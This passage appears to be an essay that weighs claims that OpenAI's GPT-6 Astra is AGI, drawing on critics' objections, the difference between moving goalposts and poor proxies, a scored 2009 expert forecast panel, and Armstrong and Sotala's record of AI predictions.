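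ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a step change but declines to call it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score would leave much of what people have to learn untested. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly told Information Age that the benchmark tests one specific part of intelligence.

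Gary Marcus responded to Huang by citing the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Neither Huang nor Brockman had claimed that Astra could do eight of the ten, as the bet requires.

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Joscha Bach, a veteran AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. Musser also quotes Ben Goertzel, who helped run the 2009 survey. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that does a computer scientist's tasks as well as he does would meet many definitions of human-level AI, so Goertzel seems to be applying a higher standard.

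Whether Bach's objection holds depends on whether AGI is defined as a level of performance or a way of learning. How much a model had to read is irrelevant to Chen and colleagues, who consider only performance, but it matters under ARC Prize's definition, which includes efficiency. Yet on ARC Prize's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the typical person. It now learns some new things faster than people do, after training that no person could get through in a lifetime.

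The most prominent sceptical figure comes from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). ZDNet Korea and EuroZprávy both report that 76% of the researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. ZDNet Korea presents this as three in four experts saying that AGI is still far off, but the question was about whether scaling would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive or whether it already existed. A researcher could think that larger models alone would fail and still expect a new idea to succeed within a year. The answers do suggest that most respondents didn't regard the models of early 2025 as AGI, since anyone who did would hardly doubt that the approach could produce it. Astra came out 18 months after the survey, so the answers don't reflect what respondents think of it.

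### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

Chen and colleagues accuse their critics of accepting each new AI success and then predicting failure at the next step. According to ZDNet Korea, Chen and colleagues regard this as a determination to keep doubting rather than a scientific theory. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after every advance, though he thinks AI companies are now trying to erase it.

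Sometimes, however, a machine's success shows that the test was a poor proxy, meaning that it didn't measure the ability it was supposed to stand for. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that any machine able to pass a law exam can do a junior lawyer's job. One passes, and she gives it a routine case. A machine that can do the job would handle the case properly 95% of the time, and one that can't would manage it 20% of the time. If it fails, the probability that it can do the job is

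(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%.

If the machine succeeds, the same calculation gives 98%. A forecaster who becomes more sceptical after a failure isn't moving the goalposts, because a success would have made her more confident. A critic who would have dismissed the machine whether it succeeded or failed isn't responding to evidence.

This suggests a way to tell the two apart. A critic who rejects a test after a machine has passed it should be able to say what passing was supposed to predict, show that the prediction failed, and name a result that would have satisfied her. Her case is even stronger if she said all this before the machine passed.

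The reaction to Deep Blue meets this standard, because Deep Blue plainly lacked the general intelligence that people had expected of a chess champion. ARC Prize also did well, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It has also admitted that it was wrong to expect that machines able to solve the games would still need more actions than people. Marcus and Brundage wrote their list 21 months before Astra's release, so Marcus can't have invented it in response to Huang.

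Whether a five-minute win counts as passing the Turing test depends partly on which version people had in mind. For decades, people considered passing the test a strong indicator of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two-hour interviews in 2002, and when respondents to the 2009 survey asked about the test, the organisers told them to imagine one lasting an hour. Anyone who had those versions in mind can dismiss a five-minute win without changing standards. People who would once have accepted a five-minute test need another reason to dismiss it, such as GPT-4o doing no better than ELIZA, which shows that a short test can fail to detect a large difference in ability.

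Walsh's objection is weaker. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but the bet is almost impossible to lose, even against a very reliable machine. If people tried 1,000 easy tasks and a machine had an independent 99.5% chance of success at each, they would find at least one failure more than 99% of the time. Walsh could make this a fair test by naming the tasks in advance, or choosing them at random and saying how many failures he would allow.

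People can also make the standard for human-level AI easier to meet. Chen and colleagues chose examples for their first two levels that they believed models had already met, so those levels were unlikely to count against them. They can reply that many people would have accepted the first level as human-level AI ten years ago. OpenAI has less of an excuse, because its Charter sets a demanding economic standard, yet Brockman described AGI as a spiritual concept when he had to say whether the company had achieved it.

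### Scoring the 2009 panel

The table compares the 2009 panel's median dates with what AI had done by the end of November 2026, under lenient and strict readings of each milestone.

| Yardstick | 50% year | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 2030 | Passed, in 2019 if multiple-choice questions without diagrams are enough | A child's general abilities: not shown |
| Turing test | 2040 | Passed in 2025, in five-minute games with ordinary judges | Two hours with expert interrogators: not shown |
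| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Passed in November 2026, if an expert may guide the work | Choosing the questions and making discoveries in several fields without guidance: not shown |
| Superhuman AI | 2045 | Partly passed: ahead of the best people in some areas, such as parts of mathematics | Far better than people in virtually every domain: not passed |

On the lenient reading, AI passed the first three milestones between 11 and 19 years before their median dates, and in the order of those dates. If AlphaFold's predictions in 2020 count as Nobel-quality science, AI reached that milestone 25 years early and before it passed the Turing test, an order some respondents had expected.

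None of this makes the forecasts wrong, because an event is as likely to happen before its 50% year as after it. For the Turing test, the panel's median year for a 10% chance was 2020, and a straight line from there to 50% in 2040 gives about a 20% chance of a pass by 2025. Events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

The reading also determines how good the forecast looks. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The same straight line gives a 22% chance of a pass by 2026. If AI has passed the test, the panel scores 0.78², or 0.61, which is much worse than always saying 50%. If it hasn't, the panel scores 0.22², or 0.05, which is excellent. Respondents who had imagined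 an hour of ordinary conversation fall somewhere in between, because the Finnish games were about long enough but too small a test to settle whether AI has passed.

None of the median dates has passed, so the table can show that the panel's dates were too late but not yet that they were too early. If no machine has a child's general abilities by 2035, that will start to count against the 2030 date under the strict reading.

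Language models improved rapidly at exams, conversation and mathematics together, so the three early arrivals are not independent tests of the panel's skill. Anyone who failed to foresee that progress would have predicted all three too late. The panel's optimism looks good on the lenient reading, but people who attend AGI conferences would have done well in any period of fast progress, whatever their reasons. The order of the milestones is slightly better evidence of skill because general optimism doesn't explain it, but a random guess would put three milestones in the right order one time in six.

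### The wider record of AI predictions

A panel of 21 people is too small to show whether experts can predict AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a larger record of 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. People with relevant expertise made 62 of those dated predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

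Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year by which the predictor put the chance at 50% if there was one, and the median of a group's answers. When someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjustment.

The experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, given by 34% of the experts and 39% of the others, was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their waiting times had much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had added nothing detectable. They also found little support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

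They attribute experts' poor predictions to a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster can check her prediction the next day, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years may have retired before the date arrives. Of the 2009 medians, only the one for the third-grade milestone, 21 years away, falls in the popular range. The others were 31 and 36 years away, so the panel wasn't just repeating the usual answer.

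Using one date per prediction hides the differences between milestones, so some of the predictions that are fifty years apart may come from people who expected similar progress but had different machines in mind. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Language models can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but they can't grease a car without a robot body, so a single year can't show how much of his prediction has come true.

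The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they look. Only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012, so a 1970 forecast that AI would take sixty years couldn't be among them. Later predictions may also succeed even if they resemble the ones that failed. "Twenty years away" was wrong in 1965, but in 2006 it meant 2026, when people were seriously arguing about whether AGI had arrived.

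Armstrong and Sotala's most useful distinction is between progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, and progress that needs a new insight, which they don't. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. They doubted that anyone could estimate when mathematicians would solve it, though they thought its age suggested that a proof probably wasn't close. The proof came 14 years later, and an AI system did much of the work.
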